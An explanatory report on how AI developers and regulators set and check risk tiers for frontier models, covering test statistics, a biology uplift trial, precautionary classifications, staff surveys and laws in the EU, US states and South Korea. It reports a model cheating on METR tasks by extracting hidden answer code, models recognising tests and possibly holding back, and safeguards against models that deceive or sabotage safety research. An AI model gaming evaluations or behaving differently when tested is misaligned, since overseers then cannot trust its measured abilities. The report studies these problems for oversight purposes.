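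The filing does not specify a model, an amount of acceleration or a date, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Under the policy's provisions for automated R&D, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, which other AI systems would search for threats, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. It is less clear whether Anthropic must already obtain an outside review, because that duty depends on a Risk Report covering a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic was also considering further changes to the policy to keep humans in control of model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

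### Separate tiers for separate dangers

Opus 5.5 has no single tier under Anthropic's policy. It is past one biological threshold and below another, and Anthropic made a separate finding for research and none for hacking. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but that rating doesn't determine the model's level in biology. The EU, by contrast, has one class for systemic risk, so the provider of a model classified for its programming ability has the same duty to assess biological risks as the provider of one classified for its knowledge of viruses.

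Separate tiers let a developer match safeguards to each danger. If a model is excellent at hacking but poor at biology, filters on questions about viruses would inconvenience biologists while protecting almost nobody. The EU's single class is less precise, but it prevents a provider from avoiding the examination of a danger by leaving it out of its framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), a separate document, explains how the company's practices fit EU and Californian law.

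The approach can miss dangers that combine several abilities. A model might be just below both the hacking and biology thresholds, yet help someone steal data from a laboratory and then make sense of it. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly address this because they must assess overall risk as well as each threat. The sabotage threshold also combines abilities with circumstances, so the same model can pose more risk when it has access to more of a company's systems. Evidence from outside the tests can also affect the assessment. In September Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

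### The case for letting developers decide

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. They can test versions without safeguards, look at training records and examine models that no outsider has used. For automated R&D, they also hold the data on how fast their research is moving. Zinner notes that readers of Anthropic's filing have too little of the forecasting evidence to assess the determination. Developers' greater knowledge is a strong reason for them to produce the evidence but a weaker reason for them to have the final say, since METR could check Anthropic's arithmetic once the company had given it the unredacted report.

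AI companies can also classify their models quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, describes how the company had run tests over the previous few days and concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI gathered more evidence and confirmed the level on 1 September. The Commission took two months to designate ByteDance under the Digital Markets Act, even though it mostly used figures that ByteDance already had. If a regulator had to approve every classification, a dangerous model could go without extra safeguards for weeks, unless the developer had to apply the higher tier in the meantime.

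The third argument is that company thresholds describe actual hazards. CB-1 refers to a person, a weapon and a scale of damage, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP measures training compute rather than what a model can do. A company's framework can also cover a small specialised model that is far below the EU threshold. The drawback is that every important term needs interpretation, and the company that wants to sell the model decides what counts as "significant" help.

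Anthropic classifies its own models, but its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. It justifies following its own plans for now partly on the grounds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is an argument against pausing unilaterally, and it applies equally when an outside body assigns the tier.

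## What happens when tests cannot settle a model's tier?

Tests can often show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can rarely show that it lacks one. Developers already face this problem, and an outside body that assigned tiers would face it too. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer once, under fair conditions, testers know that it can. If it fails, they know only that it failed on those attempts, with those instructions and tools. A developer that wants to keep a model in the lower tier has to argue from failures like these.

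### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model's true chance of success at a task is p. The chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, testers usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 failures, p is about 26%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the model succeeds less than 26% of the time. That is weak assurance about a cyberattack. After 30 failures, the upper bound is still about 9.5%. An attacker can also keep trying, so the last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts if the true success rate equals the upper bound.

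| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 20 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

The formula covers repeated attempts at a single task. Thirty failures on one hacking problem reveal little about a different problem, so a developer needs many tasks as well as many attempts.

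Published error margins can understate how uncertain a test result is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a common method of calculating them, which repeatedly draws random samples from a model's recorded attempts and measures how much the score varies. OpenAI warns that the resulting intervals can be too narrow when a model almost always fails. If every recorded attempt failed, every sample will contain only failures, so the interval will run from 0% to 0% even if there were only three attempts.

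Successes also need checking. A model with web access may look up the answer to a test question, which raises its score without showing that it could have worked the answer out.

### Why a failed test can understate ability

The upper bounds account only for chance in the test results. They apply to the model as the testers ran it, and someone else may get it to perform better.

Tests most often underestimate a model because of weak prompting or tools. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on speeding up a piece of low-level code, and counted a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold, more than twice its result with Anthropic's standard setup. The standard result was therefore well short of 300, and Anthropic would have underestimated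 the model if nobody had tried the other scaffold.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for instance by being more careful or holding back. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. He agrees with Anthropic that this hasn't distorted the results much so far, but expects later versions to get better at spotting tests and to mention it less.

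Tests can also be too easy or too short. Developers often use tasks that are easier than what the threshold describes. A model that can't fix an ordinary software bug can't replace a researcher, so failing the easier task rules out the harder ability. But if a model passes, the developer has no evidence either way about the harder ability. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of a standard set of hacking exercises when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in hacking.

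Long tasks are expensive to write and to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of software tasks in January, it more than doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or more, but these were still only 31 of the 228 tasks.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the danger depends on what a person can do with a model's help, so the most direct test is an uplift trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public such trial. In summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety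 filters switched off.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

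The researchers therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a later analysis, which suggested that a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, or from reducing the success rate by a quarter to more than doubling it. Other results hint at a real but modest benefit. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

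The result does not settle the tier for a developer. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both depend on whether a model gives a novice meaningful or significant help. A factor of 2.6 would probably count, reasonable people could disagree about 1.4, and 0.74 clearly would not count. The trial is better evidence against the most alarming claims about the models of mid-2025, since it makes a fivefold or tenfold benefit on a typical task unlikely.

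The trial may also have missed what a more skilful user could achieve. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to set one up and obtain materials.

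### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270?

Even a test that a computer can score may not settle a model's tier. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

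METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and this gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

A cheating attempt is hard to score because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure means assuming the model couldn't have, which may be wrong. Discarding such attempts, in this case, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

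The difference matters for classification. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A model that could reliably carry out projects that long would be much closer to doing AI research by itself.

METR still judged Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol wasn't far beyond its rivals. That is probably right, but the trend is the weakest evidence when a model's capabilities have jumped suddenly, which is also when a developer most needs the test to work.

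### Classifying a model as a precaution

In a precautionary classification, a developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold places it in the higher tier because the evidence can't rule that tier out. This shifts the burden of proof in much the same way as the EU's presumption, except that the developer imposes the burden on itself.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard without deciding whether the model needed it. Its policy at the time required these stronger protections for a model that had reached a threshold, and also for one that Anthropic hadn't yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had made that determination for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but couldn't yet make it for Opus 4.

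The ASL-3 protections include more than 100 security controls for the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's servers. Because the weights are very large, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives Anthropic a better chance of noticing. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had started preparing these measures while its best model still didn't need them. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

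Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for experts to review, and quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without them would have been deeply irresponsible. OpenAI explained its classification of GPT-5, its next major model, in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent.

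On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra. A model can reach that level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence". On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, the company declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

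OpenAI describes the further evidence in its September announcement. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to build an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. In an operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

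These attacks succeeded, so they settle much more than high scores could, but not everything. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while the announcement describes attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same to other systems, which seems reasonable.

OpenAI imposed most of its internal restrictions on Astra while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the Critical level. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It also held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra wasn't involved. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical level, because it had put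 new safety requirements in place. The September announcement was mainly about limits on release.

Astra's case ended quickly because testers can safely attack a real browser on an isolated computer. Nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Precautionary classifications in biology are therefore likely to last much longer than those in cybersecurity.

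### Asking the staff

When a model passes the tests meant to rule out an ability, its developer can ask the people who work with the model whether it has that ability. Anthropic did this for automated research. Until its policy changed in late February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have counted as safely under the threshold. Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey of people who work with the model.

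The survey covered 18 members of the technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Two called it a nearly complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had decided that the survey would count towards ruling out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of how much it multiplied productivity was below 3. The median was 2, well below the limit, but the mean was 3.2, so the second condition would not have been met if it had used the mean. The first condition was lenient, since it would still have been met if eight of the 18 participants had thought the model was a full replacement.

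For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people, including some who weren't heavy users to avoid a sample of people whose work was unusually easy to automate. This brought in people who knew the model less well. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the last five. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16. This time it had set no rule in advance.

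METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The most serious is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance that the model was about to cross the threshold would have produced the same reassuring result as 16 who saw no chance. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to decide the classification, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with the five people whose answers pointed to higher risk, and one of them never directly answered the question.

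METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a field of research. A company that has to classify a model before release has no such evidence from public use.

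thezvi also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel. He didn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous either, but he called the evidence flimsy and pointed to the potential for groupthink and social pressure among employees.

Staff judgement is still useful, because people who use a model for weeks see things that an eight-hour task can't show. Anthropic's staff reported, for example, that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans when it got new information. Specific observations like this are better evidence than the vote. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%, all of which would be easy to adopt. It also doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, which better wording won't fix.

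### Is precaution a good rule?

The main argument for precautionary classification is that proof may come too late or not at all. If Anthropic had waited for the result of the novice trial, which included Opus 4, before adding protections, it would have added them about nine months after the model's release and still wouldn't have known whether the model was past the threshold. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent for this reason.

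Legitimate users bear part of the burden. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters sometimes block harmless questions, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more inconvenience at first than it ultimately wants. This seems acceptable for a few months while a developer gathers evidence.

But a precautionary classification may last indefinitely. To lift it, the developer has to rule out the ability, and it adopted the classification because it couldn't. Newer models are usually more capable, so the same doubt applies to them, as it did to GPT-5 after ChatGPT agent. In September 2026, 16 months after Opus 4, Anthropic still described the lower biological threshold as "treated as reached". Models are much better now, so the protections are probably justified.

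Precaution also makes the tier less informative. One commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but the difference matters a lot to a government trying to find out whether AI can already help novices make weapons. Developers could fix this by always stating whether they have shown that a model has an ability or only failed to rule it out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August and September.

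A harder problem is that developers may be cautious mainly when caution requires little extra work. Anthropic had the ASL-3 protections ready when it applied them to Opus 4. With Opus 4.6, it said it was in a "gray zone" on automated research, where it was unclear how close the model was to the threshold. Under the reasoning Anthropic had used for Opus 4, that doubt might have put the model in the higher tier. Anthropic instead decided that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but met the higher tier's main requirements anyway. It already had the required security, and it wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

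In biology, Anthropic didn't go that far. It had "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about whether Opus 4.6 was below the next threshold, but kept the model under ASL-3. It had some good evidence for this. In a trial where experts with doctorates used Opus 4.6 to plan how to reconstruct a virus, their plans contained an average of 6.6 critical errors, far above the cutoff of 1.8 below which Anthropic would have been worried. But the cutoff had been 4.5 in earlier rounds, and Anthropic lowered it after consulting experts, so a model now has to perform better before it causes concern. The phrase "sufficiently far below" didn't specify how much doubt should trigger the higher tier, so Anthropic could decide that separately for each model.

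## Who checks a company's classification of its own model?

A developer that writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results also has a financial interest in the outcome, because a higher tier can delay a release. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day, and the safeguards for the higher tier would take another 30 days to finish. Placing the model in that tier would then cost the company $150 million.

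A company's classification of its own model can be distorted even if nobody lies, because staff tend to look harder for mistakes in a result that would delay a release than in one that wouldn't. Anthropic similarly followed up only the worrying answers in its survey on Opus 4.6. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that critics liken self-classification to letting drug companies sell medicines without a regulator's clearance. The comparison is right about who decides, but drug regulators have long-established methods for trials, while AI testers still can't agree on how to score a model that cheats.

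Several laws now hold companies to what they publish, and outside evaluators examine some of the evidence, but almost none of them can change a company's classification.

### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for providers whose models are already in the systemic-risk tier. The Code has these providers define further tiers of their own inside the legal one.

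Under Measure 4.1, a provider must define "appropriate systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be "measurable" and defined "in terms of model capabilities", though the provider can add other factors, such as a model's tendency to deceive. At least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The provider can use other criteria for some risks if tiers don't suit them, but it must use tiers for four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

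This list gives companies less freedom than their own policies do. Anthropic's policy has no tier for hacking and OpenAI's has none for manipulation, but both companies have signed the Code, so each needs tiers for both risks in the framework it gives the AI Office. OpenAI's framework for the AI Office also needs a cyber tier above Critical, because Astra has already reached Critical, the highest tier in the company's Preparedness Framework.

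The provider still decides where each tier begins. It must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities or attackers get around its safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the provider can go ahead with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but it makes that determination itself.

A tier defined in measurable terms can still be hard to test. For example, a provider could define a tier by whether a model doubles the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks, but the largest public trial of this kind couldn't have reliably detected such an increase.

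The Code is meant to reduce the conflict of interest inside the company by dividing up responsibility for risk. Measure 8.1 covers four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. A provider is presumed to comply if it follows a suggested arrangement in which, for example, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products. That executive would have less to lose from a delay than the head of a product team, but still works for the company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report, describes this division of responsibility as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification and includes a checklist.

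### Outside evaluators and reports under the Code

A signatory must have independent external evaluators test its model before release, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

After release, the provider must give "an adequate number" of such evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. The provider must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

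Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. This doesn't rule out payment. A large consultancy could accept a fee from the provider without depending on it financially, but a small non-profit that relied on such fees would probably not qualify as independent.

By the time a model goes on the market, the provider must also give the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The report also includes test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads the samples may see that a model failed because of poor instructions rather than lack of ability. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The provider can redact the report only where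 national security law requires it. A provider acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one.

Nothing in the Code lets the AI Office move a model to a different tier in the provider's framework. The office may not need that power, because the AI Act allows the Commission to demand safeguards or restrict a model whatever tier the provider chose. The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* includes the Code's warning that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory could therefore apply its own tiers faithfully and still lose a dispute with the Commission about whether they were strict enough.

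### What the US state laws check

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and not mislead anyone about their compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework must describe how the company will prevent catastrophes, which Nolan summarises as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

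A company chooses its own thresholds under SB 53. The state's Attorney General can sue a company that departs from its framework, for up to $1 million per violation. A company that misjudges a model in good faith, after reasonable tests, is probably safe. In the example above, the company would save $150 million by choosing the lower tier and avoiding the delay, far more than the $20 million maximum penalty for 20 violations.

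SB 53 therefore lets the state check that a company followed its policy, without giving anyone the power to reclassify a model. But if the policy is precise, checking compliance comes close to deciding the tier. Suppose a framework commits the company to treating a model as High unless it can rule that level out. A court might then have to decide whether the company really could rule it out. A framework that leaves the matter to the leadership's judgement gives a court much less to review, so the law may encourage companies to write vague frameworks.

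New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have applied that ban regardless of the company's own tiers. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

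Illinois SB 315 adds compliance audits starting in 2028. Auditors can see internal test results and correspondence that never reach a system card, so they are more likely than the public to notice that a company ignored an inconvenient result. But unless auditors can also order a new classification, their finding that a company misread its threshold would not change the model's tier, though a regulator or court could use it as evidence.

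Two California bills from the 2025–26 session concern the people who do the checking. SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to verify AI models, and an early version gave developers a defence in some lawsuits if they passed. An organisation could refuse to certify a model if it thought the developer had chosen too low a tier. The developer would then lose the legal benefit but could keep its classification. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. This could make audits more trustworthy, but it would not change who decides a tier.

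Audits also need agreed standards. AVERI, a non-profit, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that let readers distinguish a brief audit from one with deeper access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. MINT Research also describes ways to test a model without showing its developer the questions, so that the company can't train the model on them. Google DeepMind researchers think keeping the questions secret matters most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

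### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification made as a precaution.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and that automated monitors redirected suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also withheld full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers run the model automatically at scale, and started a programme for vetted security professionals.

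These measures protect against people who misuse the model. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework also required protection against the model itself. It said OpenAI had promised safeguards at the High cyber level against a model that deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before release. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law, because SB 53 made the framework binding.

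OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Nolan reports that OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that the model lacked this autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

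Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's position is weakest on the burden of proof. It placed the model in the High cyber tier because it couldn't rule that level out. It had similar doubts about autonomy but concluded that the model fell short, so it didn't have to apply the extra safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the duty to apply them depended on long-range autonomy. The framework gave little guidance on how to judge that ability, because OpenAI had listed it as a research category and had no settled test for it, only advanced evaluations still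 in development.

The Midas Project disputed what OpenAI's High classification required, not the classification itself. OpenAI's caution worked against it, because the issue would not have arisen under its framework if it had rated the model below High. A strict reading of SB 53 could therefore discourage companies from choosing a higher tier as a precaution, unless regulators also challenge classifications that are too low.

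No official finding appears to have followed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose and change its own safety plan, and requires only that it follow the plan and be honest about it.

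California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but its central claim doesn't require the state to prove that OpenAI chose the wrong tier. The state's case is stronger if OpenAI already knew how capable its models were.

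The suit also suggests how hard it might be to contest a classification. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet decided who is right. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get the evidence, a watchdog group working from a system card has little chance of getting it.

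Attorneys general also have leverage over OpenAI because they obtained commitments about safety decisions when the company restructured, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group adds that OpenAI's non-profit parent kept control over these decisions.

### Asking the ministry in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires an operator to first work out whether its AI is "high-impact", a category for uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions. An operator that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the classification, and the ministry can consult an expert committee.

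A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might think the software falls outside the high-impact category because a manager makes the final choice. Asking the ministry lets the company find out whether this is correct before it spends money on compliance or risks a penalty.

The procedure has two limits as an example for other countries. First, only the operator can ask for confirmation, so a company that expects an unwelcome answer can classify its own product without asking the ministry. Second, the category depends on what people use the AI for, which an official can often judge from a description. Confirming that a model was below OpenAI's Critical level would be harder, because the ministry would need testers, access to the model and some way to interpret failed tests. The law deals with the most compute-intensive models separately, through a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

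| Regime | What someone outside the company can check | Can they change the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office reads the framework and Model Report; evaluators test the model | No, but the Commission can demand safeguards or restrict the model under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | The Attorney General checks whether the company followed its framework and was honest about it | No |
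| New York RAISE Act | A state office and the Attorney General check similar duties from 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors check the company from 2028 | Not through an audit finding alone |
| California SB 813 | Private organisations with state approval would verify models | No, but they could withhold certification |
| California AB 1405 | The state would register auditors and set standards for them | No |
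| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The ministry confirms whether a use is high-impact | Yes, if the operator asks |

### Government testers and METR

Two government bodies already have the testers a ministry would need to check a company's classification. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both examine leading models, often before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. Their staff don't rely on AI companies for their salaries, so they are more independent than a paid contractor. But both bodies rely on the companies for early access, and neither can veto a company's classification.

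Government testing has improved safeguards. In 2025 CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed, and the UK institute tested the model's protections against biological misuse. But OpenAI itself had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

OpenAI sees outside evaluation as support for its own decisions. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as tests that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. An outside evaluator in this role can embarrass a company that misclassifies its model, but only if the evaluator is free to publish.

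METR probably came closest to contesting a tier when it judged that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic later told investors that it had crossed it, but there is no public evidence that METR's review influenced the decision. There also appears to be no public case of an outside evaluator's finding moving a model from one tier to another.

METR has also had very little time for some of its work. When two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave them two days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two more visits brought the total to six days. The three had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan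 Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

More time would not remove the limits of the tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to learn much from a test about what a model will do in other settings. An outsider can still interpret inconclusive results, and loses nothing if the model ends up in the higher tier.

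### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. With that access, evaluators could follow a model through training, talk to the people who test it and read the arguments behind a classification. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside audits.

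Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they have other significant business with. By that standard Accenture is a poor choice, even if it is too large to depend on Anthropic's money. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund themselves.

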